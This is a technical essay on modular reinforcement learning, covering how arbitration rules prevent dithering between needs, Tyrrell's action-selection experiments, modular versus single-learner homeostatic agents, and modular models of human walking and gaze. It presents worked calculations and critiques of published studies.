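The animal is less likely to interrupt a meal when the water is farther away. Suppose again that the food and water are ten steps apart, that the reward for a bite or a drink equals the current need, and that each module counts only its next reward. If the animal leaves the food, its next bite is delayed by two steps, one out and one back, so the food module loses 1 − γ² = 0.19 for each unit of hunger. If the animal takes another bite, a drink ten steps away is delayed by one step, so the water module loses γ¹⁰(1 − γ) = 0.035 for each unit of thirst. Under the loss rules, the animal therefore leaves only when its thirst exceeds 5.4 times its hunger. Under the highest-value rule, which compares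 a bite now with a drink ten steps away, it leaves when thirst exceeds 2.9 times hunger.

| Rule | γ | Thirst needed to leave the food, as a multiple of hunger | Highest level either need reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the larger need | none | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Highest-value | 0.9 | 2.9 | About 35 |
| Loss rules | 0.9 | 5.4 | About 30 |
| Highest-value | 0.99 | 1.1 | About 180 |
| Loss rules | 0.99 | 2.2 | About 40 |
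| Stay until satisfied | none | no limit | 27 |

Humphrys's answer is therefore right for this animal at a discount factor of 0.9. Values that reflect distance prevent the fatal dithering without any timer or bonus. Once the animal has taken one step towards the water, it doesn't turn back, because thirst needs to be only 2.3 times hunger for it to carry on. At 0.99, however, the highest-value rule is hardly better than serving the larger need, and the animal would probably die before its needs levelled off. The loss rules do better because leaving the food still loses two steps and staying loses one, however close γ is to 1.

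The calculation also assumes exact values. Halfway between the food and the water, with both needs equal, the modules' losses are equal. One step later they differ by a factor of 1.23 if γ is 0.9, but only 1.02 if γ is 0.99. In the second case, an error of a few percent in either module's estimates could make the animal turn back. A small bonus for the current goal would prevent this, so momentum may still be useful for an agent with learned, imperfect values.

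### Which rules dither

Humphrys arranged the arbitration rules on a scale of single-mindedness. The highest-value rule is at one end because it follows one module without concessions to the others. The collective methods, including the summed-value rule, are at the other end, and he expected them to be prone to dithering. He placed W-learning in between because one module usually has control but the others can correct it. He also thought that an arbiter should sometimes be able to choose a compromise action, but that an agent that always compromised would never complete anything.

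This ordering is a prediction, since Humphrys did not test the collective methods. He scored the methods he ran by total points, which don't separate time lost to switching from other mistakes.

Minsky's animal doesn't fit the ordering very well. With two modules, the loss under each module's preferred action falls entirely on the other module, so the worst loss and the total loss are the same. The animal therefore leaves the food at the same point under the summed-value rule and the loss rules. It leaves earlier under the highest-value rule, supposedly the most single-minded. That rule doesn't account for how leaving delays the next bite by a round trip, while one more bite barely affects the distant drink.

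The loss rules and the summed-value rule differ when there are more modules. Suppose the animal has one module for food, which is at hand, and six modules with goals at the water ten steps south, all with equal rewards. Each southern module would lose 0.035 if the animal took another bite, and the food module would lose 0.19 if it stepped south instead, so the loss rules keep it eating. Together the six would lose 0.21, so the summed-value rule sends it south. The animal then serves all six goals, so this isn't dithering yet. But if the majority changes along the way, the animal can turn back, like the agent that walked back and forth between four goals.

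That agent's modules were egocentric Q-learners, like Humphrys's. Summed Sarsa modules with full information match a single learner, and an agent following that learner's best policy never walks halfway to a goal and back for nothing, because that only delays the reward. Summing may therefore cause dithering with Q-learning modules, as Humphrys predicted, but probably not with fully informed Sarsa modules.

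### Tyrrell's simulated animals

The most substantial measurements come from work without learning. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated animal that had to find food, water and mates, keep clean, avoid predators and hazards, and return to its den at night. He programmed it with several action-selection schemes from ethology and robotics and tuned each by hand. He scored each scheme by the animal's genetic fitness, which depends on surviving and mating, averaged over 6,600 runs in four versions of the world.

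In the first scheme, based on drives, the animal served whichever need was strongest. Tyrrell initially calculated the drive to get water from the water deficit alone:

drive = 0.95 × deficit

He saw some dithering. The animal also walked straight over good food and water if another need was stronger, and it often failed to finish sequences such as approaching a mate, courting it and mating. He then added a stimulus that is stronger for closer and better sources:

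drive = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus)

The first term makes a thirsty animal search when it can't detect any water, and the second increases the drive when water is near. Because both terms include the deficit, a satisfied animal doesn't drink.

Suppose the drive for food has the same form, hunger is 0.5 and thirst is 0.6. The animal is standing on food, which has a stimulus of 1, and knows of distant water, which has a stimulus of 0.2. Under the first formula, it leaves for the water at once. Under the second, the drives are 0.95 for food and 0.68 for water, so if thirst stays the same, the animal eats until its hunger falls to 0.36. Tyrrell reported that the dithering disappeared. This supports Humphrys's view that the cure is to include distance and not time, although Tyrrell's evidence comes from watching the animal, not from counting switches.

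McFarland had suspected that a minor activity such as grooming would never win a contest between drives. Tyrrell found no such problem, because he had adjusted the formulas until each activity won about as often as he wanted.

Tyrrell also tested a scheme that does depend on time, the hydraulic model of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Pressure for each activity builds up like water in a tank, and performing the activity releases it. In Tyrrell's first version, a single bite emptied the tank, so the animal then switched to something else. He then made each bite drain only part of the tank, and the animal tended to concentrate on one kind of activity for a while. But the pressure stopped matching the actual need. An animal could be short of water with a nearly empty tank, or well supplied with a full one, and no setting worked both early in its life and later, when it knew where to find water.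 Tyrrell also objected to the principle, arguing that the best choice now depends only on the present state and what can happen next, not on how long a need has gone unmet.

The final scores were:

| Scheme | How it chooses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy, extended | Combines the preferences of all needs, with penalties for distant or uncertain benefits | 8.31 |
| Drives, with external stimuli | Serves the strongest need | 6.23 |
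| Hierarchical decision structure | Picks one need, then one way of serving it | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's hydraulic model | Serves the need with the most accumulated pressure | 2.71 |
| Maes's spreading activation network | Passes activation between linked behaviours | 0.25 |
| Free-flow hierarchy, plain sum | Adds up the preferences of all needs | 0 |

Pattie Maes's network was poor at sticking with an activity because it resets an activity's activation to zero as soon as it selects that activity. However, Tyrrell attributed most of the network's failures to the way it passes activation from eating back to approaching food.

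The failure of the plain sum is weaker support for Humphrys's prediction about collective methods than it first appears. Moving can serve many needs, but eating serves only hunger, so moves got the highest totals, and the animal kept moving in one direction or another and never ate, drank or mated. This happened partly because Tyrrell's sum gave approaching food about as much weight as eating it, whereas learned Q-values discount a meal that is still some steps away. Each module also has a value for every action, so the thirst module's value for eating includes the water the animal could reach after one more bite.

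Tyrrell did something similar by hand when he repaired the scheme. He penalised options more if they would take longer to bring a benefit or were more likely to be interrupted. His first penalties were so severe that even a starving animal wouldn't approach food it could clearly see, so he made them milder. He also replaced the sum with a mixture of the sum and the largest single preference. With both changes, the scheme went from the worst score to the best.

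Humphrys matched two of these schemes to his own rules, the hierarchical decision structure to the highest-value rule and the free-flow hierarchy to the summed-value rule. On that reading, an approximation to summing beat the more single-minded rule by 8.31 to 6.11, the opposite of what he expected. The gap varied a lot between worlds, from 3.61 against 3.48 in one version to 13.38 against 7.79 in another. The comparison is also imperfect, because Tyrrell calculated the strengths of the needs differently in the two schemes and the extended hierarchy does not use a pure sum. It leaves out W-learning, the rule Humphrys favoured, which did not exist yet.

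Tyrrell argued that an animal should continue an activity for a little while after the need it serves stops being the most urgent, because switching takes time. His best scheme provides for this only through stimuli that weaken with distance, and he suggested that a stronger tendency to persist might improve the scheme.

Later work in the same world challenged his ranking. Bryson reported in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* that a reactive system organised as a hierarchy did better there than fully parallel ones. Differences in performance between hand-built schemes may therefore depend as much on the designer's skill as on the principle behind each scheme.

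### A fairer test

A direct comparison of the arbitration rules needs a single world where travel takes time, and modules that learn their own values. Minsky's animal would do if the designer added a third and a fourth need, a stream that sometimes appears near the path, and a hawk. The comparison would include the highest-value rule, the pure worst-loss rule and the summed-value rule, with the summed-value rule tested on both Q-learning and Sarsa modules. Each should run with and without a bonus for the current goal, at distances of 5, 10 and 20 steps and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The designer should tune the bonus only at a distance of 10 steps, then test whether it also works at 5 and 20.

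Counting the journeys an agent abandons before it gets any reward is better than measuring switch rate, which can mislead because an agent that stops to drink at the stream has switched twice and done nothing wrong. The number of meals is also a poor measure by itself, because if needs grow at a fixed rate, any agent that survives must eat and drink the same amount in the long run. Agents would differ in how many goals they finish per visit, how high their needs rise, and how long they live. How often an agent uses the stream and how quickly it flees the hawk would show whether it has become too persistent.

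If the effect of distance on the values is enough to keep the agent on its current goal, the bonus should add little to the worst-loss rule at either discount factor. If Humphrys was right about collective methods, the summing agent should abandon the most journeys once it has more than two needs. If that happens only because each module's values assume that the module will control future actions, an agent with Sarsa modules should abandon far fewer.

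## Does dividing the agent beat a single learner?

An undivided agent that has found the best policy for one overall reward doesn't dither, and it has no modules that could overestimate their values or outvote one another. Dividing an agent introduces all these problems, so a designer needs a good reason to do it.

### The case for one reward

If the designer gives each module's reward a fixed weight and adds the results, the total is an ordinary reward. A single Q-learner with a lookup table over the full state and enough experience converges on the best policy for it. No arbiter can do better, because any modular agent's behavior in the same world is also a policy. If a modular agent scores higher on the same reward, the single learner must have lacked data, memory or good settings. With Humphrys's house robot, for example, the single learner's full table was too big for his machine.

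David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a much broader claim in "Reward is enough" (2021), proposing that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and its associated abilities in animals and machines. Their reward was a single number, which they argued could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They saw other researchers' methods for training agents on several objectives as specialised, and argued that a solution to the general problem would cover the special cases too.

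Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that Silver's team had this backwards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists of rewards also work for single rewards, but not the other way round. The paper also points out that *Reward is enough* suggests several possible rewards for a squirrel, such as survival time, reproductive success or less pain. An agent with a single reward must pursue one of these or some combination.

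### What fixed weights leave out

The main technical objection is that some good compromises are not the best choice under any weights. Foraging along the hedge (Z) in the three-module table is an example. Let f be the weight on Food and s the combined weight on Safety and Nest, which have identical values. Z beats crossing the open ground (X) only if 5f + 5s > 10f + 2s, which requires s > 1.67f. It beats going home (Y) only if s < 1.33f. No weights meet both conditions, although Z is the only action that gives every module at least 3.

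The objection is weaker if only averages matter. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between X and Y gives Food 5.5 on average and the other two modules 5, so each module does at least as well as it would with the hedge. But on any given day the robot either goes hungry or risks meeting the hawk. The limits of fixed weights therefore matter most to a designer who wants an acceptable outcome every time.

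Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict rankings, such as safety before everything else, which a single number cannot always represent. In a world with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety produces the same behaviour as a ranking. But to choose that weight, the designer has to know the smallest nonzero difference in safety between two policies.

Another argument for dividing the agent is that keeping each module's values separate lets it recalculate its totals as soon as a weight changes. It can also keep learning about goals that currently have little weight, in case they matter later.

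These are arguments for keeping several rewards separate, which one network with several heads can do without competing learners. A modular agent that adds up its modules' values with fixed weights cannot choose the hedge either.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it produces animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they conclude that one signal could not combine the two. Different urgency alone doesn't prove this, because a single reward can include a large immediate penalty for pain and a growing one for hunger. The conclusion would follow if the drives needed different discount factors, since no single reward would then have a value equal to the sum of the drives' values.

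### One reward for several needs

A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of separate rewards. If the agent can observe its own needs, the reward can depend on all of them together in any way the designer likes. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published a model of this kind, homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set-point. The model combines the distances of all the needs from their set-points into one number, the drive D, and the reward is the amount by which D falls on each step:

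r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Here H_t is the list of internal levels at time t. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

R = D(H_0) − (1 − γ) [ D(H_1) + γ D(H_2) + γ² D(H_3) + … ]

The agent cannot change its starting drive D(H_0), so it maximises reward by keeping future drives small. An animal gains nothing by letting itself get hungry to enjoy a bigger meal later, because the extra hunger lowers its reward before the meal.

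A reward of this kind also represents having enough. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a forum post, argues that telling an agent to maximise food or water without limit misrepresents such needs, because more than enough is wasteful or harmful. This is a fair objection to unlimited rewards, but a single learner with set-points avoids the problem just as well as a modular agent does.

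### Four needs in a grid world

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on this kind of task. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, which were most plentiful at the four corners of a square ten steps wide. Each resource raised one internal level. All four levels started at 0.5, had a set-point of 5 and fell by 0.004 on every step, so a level at its set-point would take 1,250 steps to fall to zero.

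The agent saw the amount of each resource in the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, and its own four levels. Each resource was concentrated near one corner, so an agent in the middle saw almost nothing useful. The agent could move in four directions. It had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps, while its levels fell.

The single learner was a deep Q-network trained on the combined reward. Its drive was:

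D = √( d_1⁴ + d_2⁴ + d_3⁴ + d_4⁴ )

where d_i is the distance of level i from its set-point. The modular agent had four deep Q-networks, one for each need. Module i received a reward only for its own level, with the drive √(d_i⁴), which equals d_i². Every module had the same 40 inputs as the single learner, including the levels of the other needs. The arbiter used the summed-value rule, and both agents made a small proportion of their moves at random.

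Performance was the average total distance of the four levels from their set-points during the second half of the agent's life. The single learner could do the task. In tests with several set-points, its levels ended up close to but slightly below the target.

They then varied how long the agents explored at random. At the longest setting, the probability of a random move fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 10,000 steps. At the shortest, it was 0.01 from the start, or about 300 random moves in a lifetime. The single learner improved steadily with longer exploration. The modular agent did about equally well at every setting, and even at the shortest it matched or beat the best single learners. Part of its advantage is therefore that the amount of exploration doesn't need tuning.

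In another test, they trained 50 agents of each kind and, from step 15,000 onwards, fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither kind had met before. Before the change, the modular agents reached stable levels sooner, while the single learners first overshot their set-points. After the change, the modular agents kept the other three needs under control, while the single learners were disrupted and did not clearly recover.

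Dulberg, Dubey, Isabel Berwian and Jonathan Cohen published a fuller study the following year, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compares the two designs in a variety of environments. The modular agents again explored without imposed randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept maintaining their levels well as the number of conflicting needs grew, which the team had predicted in 2022. The team attributes the robustness and the good scaling to the agents' own exploration and to a more efficient representation of the task in separate networks.

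### Exploration from conflict

The proposed mechanism relies on Q-learning's ability to learn from actions chosen by another policy. Suppose the water module has learned where the water is and the food module has learned nothing. The water module's values determine the total, so the agent walks to the water. While the water module exploits its knowledge, the food module explores cells that its own values gave the agent no reason to visit, and it learns if one of them contains food.

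This is plausible, but the 2022 experiment doesn't show that conflict is the cause. Varying the period of random exploration showed that the modular agent needs little added randomness, but the experiment did not remove the conflict while keeping the four networks. Changing needs cannot explain the difference, because the single learner also has a reason to leave the water once it has drunk enough.

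Another possible cause is that four networks are learning at once. An ordinary deep Q-network can change its preferred action in a large fraction of states after a few updates, and this may help it explore. An agent with four networks might change its preferred action more often, whatever the networks' rewards. If so, four networks that all learned from the same total reward would explore just as well, without any conflict between needs.

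### Network size, tuning and reward

Dulberg and colleagues gave the two agents the same number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million each, so a difference in total size cannot explain the result. The single network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and each module had 500. Each module's input was also as large as the single network's, so the modules lacked the usual advantage of handling only a small part of the environment.

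The tuning seems to favour the single learner, because the team searched for settings that suited it and then gave the same ones to the modular agent. But the best discount factor was 0.5, at which a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value. A discount factor this low also suits modules trained by Q-learning, because adding up their values is then less likely to trap the agent. It may also mean that 30,000 steps were too few for the single learner to learn about distant rewards, in which case it lacked the data that the strongest argument for a single learner assumes.

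The rewards were less well matched. Suppose one level is 4 away from its set-point and another is 2 away. The single learner's formula rewards a small improvement in the worse level eight times as much as the same improvement in the other, while the modules' combined rewards differ only by a factor of two. The performance measure counts both equally, so the modules' rewards were closer to it. The rewards also differed in size. At the start of life, the penalty for a step without any resource was 0.144 in total for the modules and 0.072 for the single learner, which might make the modular agent quicker to abandon actions that don't work.

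The mismatch matters most in the test with the fixed level. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, it is 15 away from its set-point, and the single learner's drive is at least √(15⁴) = 225. If one other level is 1 away, bringing it back to its set-point lowers the drive from 225.0022 to 225, for a total reward of 0.0022. Before the change, the same improvement would have earned 1. That level's module earns 1 in both cases.

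If the code followed the published formulas, the change therefore removed almost all of the single learner's reward for looking after its other needs. Because the reward changed along with the input, the test doesn't show that an undivided network copes badly with an unfamiliar input. It does show that when needs are combined in one formula, a need the agent can't meet can remove most of the reward for meeting the others. But the designer could have avoided this without dividing the agent, by using the sum of the four d_i² as the single learner's reward.

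The single learner's formula also gives extra weight to whichever need is in the worst state, which no sum of separate rewards, one for each need, can do exactly. This gives a designer who wants to prevent any one need from becoming severe some reason to prefer the single learner.

### Other evidence from undivided agents

Most work on homeostatic agents uses a single learner. Earlier theory assumed that the body's internal state stays the same when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set-point once and then stop. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) addresses this weakness. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses one deep learner with one reward to model how animals feed over long periods. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues have also trained undivided deep networks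 on homeostatic rewards and found that the agents changed their behaviour to suit their internal state.

These studies show that an undivided agent can balance several needs, but they don't measure how much sooner a modular agent would have learned to do so. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, treats Dulberg and colleagues' agent as an extension of the same framework, with independent sub-agents that compete over which action to take. The competition is mild because the arbiter adds up their values instead of giving one sub-agent control.

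*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* gives evidence that division can help even when there is no conflict between goals. Its agents had one task, navigation, and only their networks were divided, not the reward. To know where it was, an agent had to combine its observations with predictions from its own movements. Undivided networks needed ten times as much training as modular ones to learn which of the two was more reliable, and even then did worse on unfamiliar versions of the task.

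More data did not close the gap in that study, which is evidence against the idea that an undivided network only needs longer training. The argument for a single learner assumes a lookup table or something equally flexible, and it does not cover situations the learner has never met. The study also suggests that some of the benefit Dulberg and colleagues found could come from using separate networks, whether or not the needs conflict.

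### Separating the possible causes

Testing a few more agents in the four-needs world could settle much of this. Each should have the same overall reward (the sum of the four d_i²), the same number of parameters, and separate tuning with an equal budget.

| Agent | Each network or head learns from | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One network | The total reward | The baseline |
| One network with four heads, joint update | One need per head | A split reward, without separate networks |
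| Four networks, values summed | The total reward | Separate networks, without conflicting goals |
| Four networks, joint update | One need per network | Both |
| Four networks, Q-learning | One need per network | Dulberg and colleagues' design |

If conflict between modules produces the exploration, agents with one network per need should visit all four corners early with hardly any random moves, and agents whose four networks share the total reward should not. The advantage should also shrink when all the resources are in the same corner, because the modules then favor the same moves. If the agents with a shared reward explore just as well, conflict is not needed to explain the result.

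The researchers should run every agent for 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million steps, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 needs. If the gap between the divided agent and the single learner closes with more steps, that would mean the divided agent needs less experience to learn, which would help a robot that has to learn in one lifetime much more than a program that can practise in a simulator. If the gap stays open and widens with the number of needs, that would be a stronger argument for dividing the agent.

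They should then repeat the comparison using the original formula, √(d_1⁴ + d_2⁴ + …), as both the measure of success and the single learner's reward, while the modules keep their separate rewards. The modules can no longer represent the goal exactly, so with enough steps the single learner should overtake them. A designer would learn from the number of steps this takes how much experience an agent must be able to collect before a single learner does better.

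## Do people act like modular learners?

Most people on an unfamiliar street can stay on the pavement, avoid a lamp post and head for a shop door all at once, without first rehearsing the walk for thousands of steps as a single learner might have to. The computer scientist Dana Ballard developed one explanation with Nathan Sprague, Constantin Rothkopf and the vision scientist Mary Hayhoe. They think people run several small modules in parallel, each with values for one goal, and choose a direction by adding those values.

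The main argument for modular learning is that an undivided learner would face far more states. In the walking task of *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2013), three modules have 121 states each, 363 in total. An undivided learner would face every combination of these states, more than 1.7 million. At one decision every 300 milliseconds, a walker would need about 150 hours to meet each combination once, and a fourth module of the same size would raise that to two years.

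Ballard, Kit and colleagues (2013), in *A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition*, suggest that people run about four modules at a time, a limit they take from research on visual working memory. An executive swaps modules in and out. If another car drifts into a driver's lane on the freeway, for example, the executive activates a module that can deal with it. Ballard and colleagues call the executive the least satisfactory part of their theory, because they had few detailed recordings of eye, head and hand movements to check it against. The evidence therefore mostly concerns what happens once a set of modules is active, rather than how people pick the set.

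### A virtual walker that has to choose where to look

Sprague and Ballard, in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization* (2003), built a humanoid figure that walks along a virtual sidewalk at 1.3 metres per second. Every 300 milliseconds it turns 15 degrees left, turns 15 degrees right or goes straight on. It has three modules:

| Module | What it senses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Distance and angle to the nearest obstacle | 4 for each step without a collision |
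| Litter | Distance and angle to the nearest piece of litter | 2 for each piece collected |
| Sidewalk | Distance from the centre line and angle to it | 1 for each step on the sidewalk |

The modules learn by Sarsa, as in the pair's GM-Sarsa(0), and the arbiter uses the summed-value rule. The model adds a limit on vision, because the human eye sees fine detail only in a central area about one degree wide and cannot serve all three modules at once. Only one module can receive a new observation at each step. For the other two, a standard tracking method called a Kalman filter estimates how their states have changed since they were last observed, and how uncertain each estimate has become.

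Because the modules are unsure of their states, the walker takes the action a_E with the largest total expected value. The arbiter then calculates how much each module's uncertainty costs. For module b:

loss_b = E [ max_a ( Q_b(s_b, a) + Σ_{i≠b} Q_i^E(s_i, a) ) ] − Σ_i Q_i^E(s_i, a_E)

Q_i^E is module i's expected Q-value given its uncertainty, and E averages over the states module b might be in. The first term is the total Q-value the walker could expect if it knew b's state before choosing an action. The second is the total it expects without looking. The walker next looks for the information needed by the module with the largest loss.

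Suppose the walker can go straight or turn, and there is an even chance that a post blocks the straight path. If it does, the obstacle module values going straight at 0 and turning at 4. If not, it values both at 4. Its expected values are therefore 2 for going straight and 4 for turning. The other two modules together value going straight at 3 and turning at 2, so turning has the higher total, 6 to 5. If the walker looked first, half the time it would see the post and turn, for a total of 6, and half the time it would see a clear path and go straight, for a total of 7. The average is 6.5, so the expected loss from uncertainty about the post is 0.5. If the litter module's values are also uncertain, but turning would be best however that uncertainty was resolved, the expected loss from it is zero.

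This rule resembles W-learning because the module facing the largest loss gets control. But it applies only to eye movements, while the sum of the modules' values determines walking.

Sprague and Ballard compared the rule with random looking and with letting the modules take turns, in 500 trials of 20 seconds for each condition. When one module could look at every step, the rule earned 0.034 more reward per step than taking turns. A walker that acts at random collects 4.06 per step, mostly for not colliding, and measured from that baseline the gain is 3.6%. They calculated that over an hour the gain equals the reward lost to about 92 collisions or 184 missed pieces of litter. The advantage shrank when they blocked a third or two thirds of the looks, perhaps because the modules had learned their Q-values with perfect information. These were all simulations, and Sprague and Ballard noted that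 testing whether human gaze works this way would require experiments on people.

### Learning a share of one reward

The virtual walker's designers told each module what it had earned. A brain may receive only one overall signal, which leaves the modules to work out how much of it each of them earned. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, proposed a method for this. Each module keeps an estimate r̂_i of its own reward in each state, and at each step it also receives the sum of the other active modules' estimates. A step goes as follows:

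1. The active modules add up their Q-values, and the agent chooses an action, with some randomness.
2. The agent receives the total reward G.
3. Each module subtracts the others' estimates from G and moves its own estimate towards what is left:

r̂_i ← (1 − β) r̂_i + β ( G − Σ_{j≠i} r̂_j )

4. Each module makes an ordinary Sarsa update with r̂_i in place of the reward.

The method can recover each module's reward only if the agent pursues different combinations of goals. Suppose the path module earns 0.8, the obstacle module 1 and the litter module 4. If the path and obstacle modules always run together, they receive only the total of 1.8, and if both estimates start at 0, they settle at 0.9 each. If the agent sometimes runs each of the three possible pairs, the totals are 1.8, 4.8 and 5, and only the true rewards fit all three.

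Rothkopf and Ballard warn that wrong shares of the reward cause chaotic behaviour when the agent activates a new subset of modules. This depends on the kind of error. Adding a constant to all of one module's values doesn't change a choice based on the sum across modules. But the error can also vary with the action, as when the modules divide a penalty for turning incorrectly. With only one of the affected modules active, the agent would then turn too often or too rarely.

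The learning rate β can't be too large, because all the active modules correct the same error. With four modules and β at 0.5, they together correct it twice over, so a total that was 1 too high becomes 1 too low. Rothkopf and Ballard showed that the estimates converge if (k − 1)β is below 1, where k is the largest number of modules active together. They also gave each module its own rate:

β_i = σ_i² / ( Σ_j σ_j² + σ_noise² )

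Here σ_i² is the uncertainty of module i's estimate and σ_noise² is the noise in the observed reward. With no noise, if a practised module has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a new one has 0.9, the new module makes 90% of the correction, so the practised one keeps most of what it has learned.

They first tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid, where an agent gathered food and avoided a predator. Every 50 steps, the program drew three food sources from a pool of 15 and one predator from a pool of five. The estimates approached the true rewards with β between 0.01 and 0.2 but not with β at 0.5, as the condition would suggest for four active modules. The learner with individual rates was the fastest. They then tested the method on a three-dimensional sidewalk, with two or three modules active on each walk. After 1,000 walks, the reward estimates, learned from total rewards alone, were close to the true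 values of 0.8, 1 and 4.

These results show that modules can learn from a single reward signal, as long as the total reward is a plain sum and every module has access to the others' combined estimate. Rothkopf and Ballard assume this access and do not propose a brain mechanism for it.

### Reading the weights from a path

Researchers who study a walker can record the path, but they don't know what the walker values. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates rewards from behaviour, and the 2013 paper adapts it to modules.

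Rothkopf and Ballard first solve each module's task once, with a reward of 1, as Humphrys did, to get its basic Q-values. Only one multiplier per module, the weight w_i, then remains unknown. They assume that a walker takes actions with higher total values more often:

P(a | s) = e^(η Σ_i w_i Q_i(s_i, a)) / Σ_b e^(η Σ_i w_i Q_i(s_i, b))

The constant η sets how consistently the walker picks the best action. The method searches for weights that add up to 1 and make the recorded steps most probable. Earlier methods had to solve the whole learning problem again for every candidate reward.

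The published derivation then mistakenly replaces the denominator with a separate sum for each module. The result does not equal the formula above, and its probabilities no longer add up to 1 over the actions. Later work keeps the single sum.

The method still recovered the weights well in simulation. Rothkopf and Ballard gave a virtual walker known weights, recorded its paths and estimated the weights from them, repeating this 100 times for each set of weights on a grid. With a term that favours small weights, the typical error was below 0.15 for almost all sets. A single 40-metre walk of 300 steps was often enough, although the estimates were significantly off when the sidewalk had fewer than about 20 objects. Walkers with most of their weight on obstacles took very different paths from one run to the next, but the method recovered their weights too.

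However, the walker that produced these paths was a modular agent with the same states as the model, so the test shows that the method finds the weights when modules exist, but not whether people have modules.

### Where people look

Some of the evidence comes from where people look. Ballard and colleagues describe a virtual sidewalk with distractions that included an upside-down cow. People looked at these while they waited to start, but ignored them almost completely once they were walking and collecting litter. Rothkopf and Ballard found in 2009 that people look at the centre of an object they want to pick up and at the edges of one they want to avoid, even when the two differ only in colour. They took this as a sign of separate modules. An undivided learner would probably do the same, though, because a person needs to locate an object's edge to get round it and its centre to reach it.

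In 2012 Brian Sullivan and colleagues, including Rothkopf, Ballard and Hayhoe, tested the gaze model more directly in a driving simulator. They asked people to follow another car while holding an exact speed. When the researchers added random noise to the car's speed, drivers checked the speedometer more closely, but only if the instructions had given priority to speed. The loss formula implies this result, since uncertainty causes little loss when little reward depends on it. In 2014 Leif Johnson and colleagues presented a model that gives each driving module a priority and a noise level, and it closely matched human gaze in a virtual driving task.

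Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe (2017) tracked people's eyes as they walked through a virtual room, following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. Moving objects did not attract more looks if they were irrelevant to the task, which counts against the idea that people look at whatever is most conspicuous. Much of the behaviour fitted the modular model, but the researchers also found several deviations which suggested that the modules interact. They called the model a useful but incomplete starting point.

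### Fitting the model to 25 walkers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of 25 students from this virtual room. Wearing a headset, the students physically walked through a space of 8.5 by 7.3 metres with a curved path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. They were told to follow the path, to follow it and avoid obstacles, to follow it and collect targets, or to do all three. Each student made four walks under each of these four instructions, with a new layout each time, and nobody was paid for targets.

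The model's value for a step towards or away from an object is:

Q = r γ^d

In this formula, d is the distance to the object after the step, and r and γ are the reward and discount factor for that type of object. The arbiter adds these values over all the objects in the room. For each student and instruction, the team fitted the three rewards and three discount factors to three walks, then used them to predict the fourth. They measured the average angle between the model's chosen direction and the student's. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average.

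| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided learner, fixed discount factor | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |
| Modules, discount factors fixed at 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Modules, rewards fixed at 1, −1 or 0 | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Modules, both fitted | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |

The full model's error is about 22.5 degrees, the width of one of its 16 possible directions, which is respectable for a model with a handful of parameters per person. Fitting both the rewards and the discount factors helped mainly when students had targets to collect, and made no clear difference in the first two conditions. In the model with discount factors of 0.99, the number of objects hit also did not change appropriately with the instructions.

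More impressively, combining values from two of the conditions nearly reproduced the weights fitted directly to walks with all three goals. The team took the obstacle values from the second condition and the target values from the third, and averaged the path values from both. The combined weights were 0.18 for targets, 0.42 for obstacles and 0.41 for the path, compared with 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40 from the direct fit. The discount factors matched about as well. People apparently valued obstacles the same whether or not they also had targets to collect. These are averages over all the students, so the match might be looser for individuals, and the students did the conditions in the same order.

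Obstacle avoidance kept some weight even when the instructions didn't mention obstacles, perhaps because people are used to avoiding them in real rooms. An obstacle's influence also fades faster with distance than a target's, with discount factors of 0.68 and 0.77. If distance is measured in the model's grid cells, an obstacle outweighs a target at the same distance up to about seven cells, or 4 metres, and the target outweighs the obstacle beyond that.

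The model includes no learning. The students had been walking all their lives, and nobody recorded how their values had formed. So the experiment supports the idea that people choose like an agent with several modules, but it doesn't test whether they learn like one.

### Other explanations of the same paths

The undivided learner's errors of 51 to 60 degrees do not rule out a single joint value function in the walkers. That learner had to estimate the rewards of a very large state space from about 300 recorded steps per person and condition, whereas a person could have learned a joint value function from a lifetime of experience before the experiment. The comparison shows that the modular method needs less data, which is useful to researchers but is little evidence that the walkers are modular learners.

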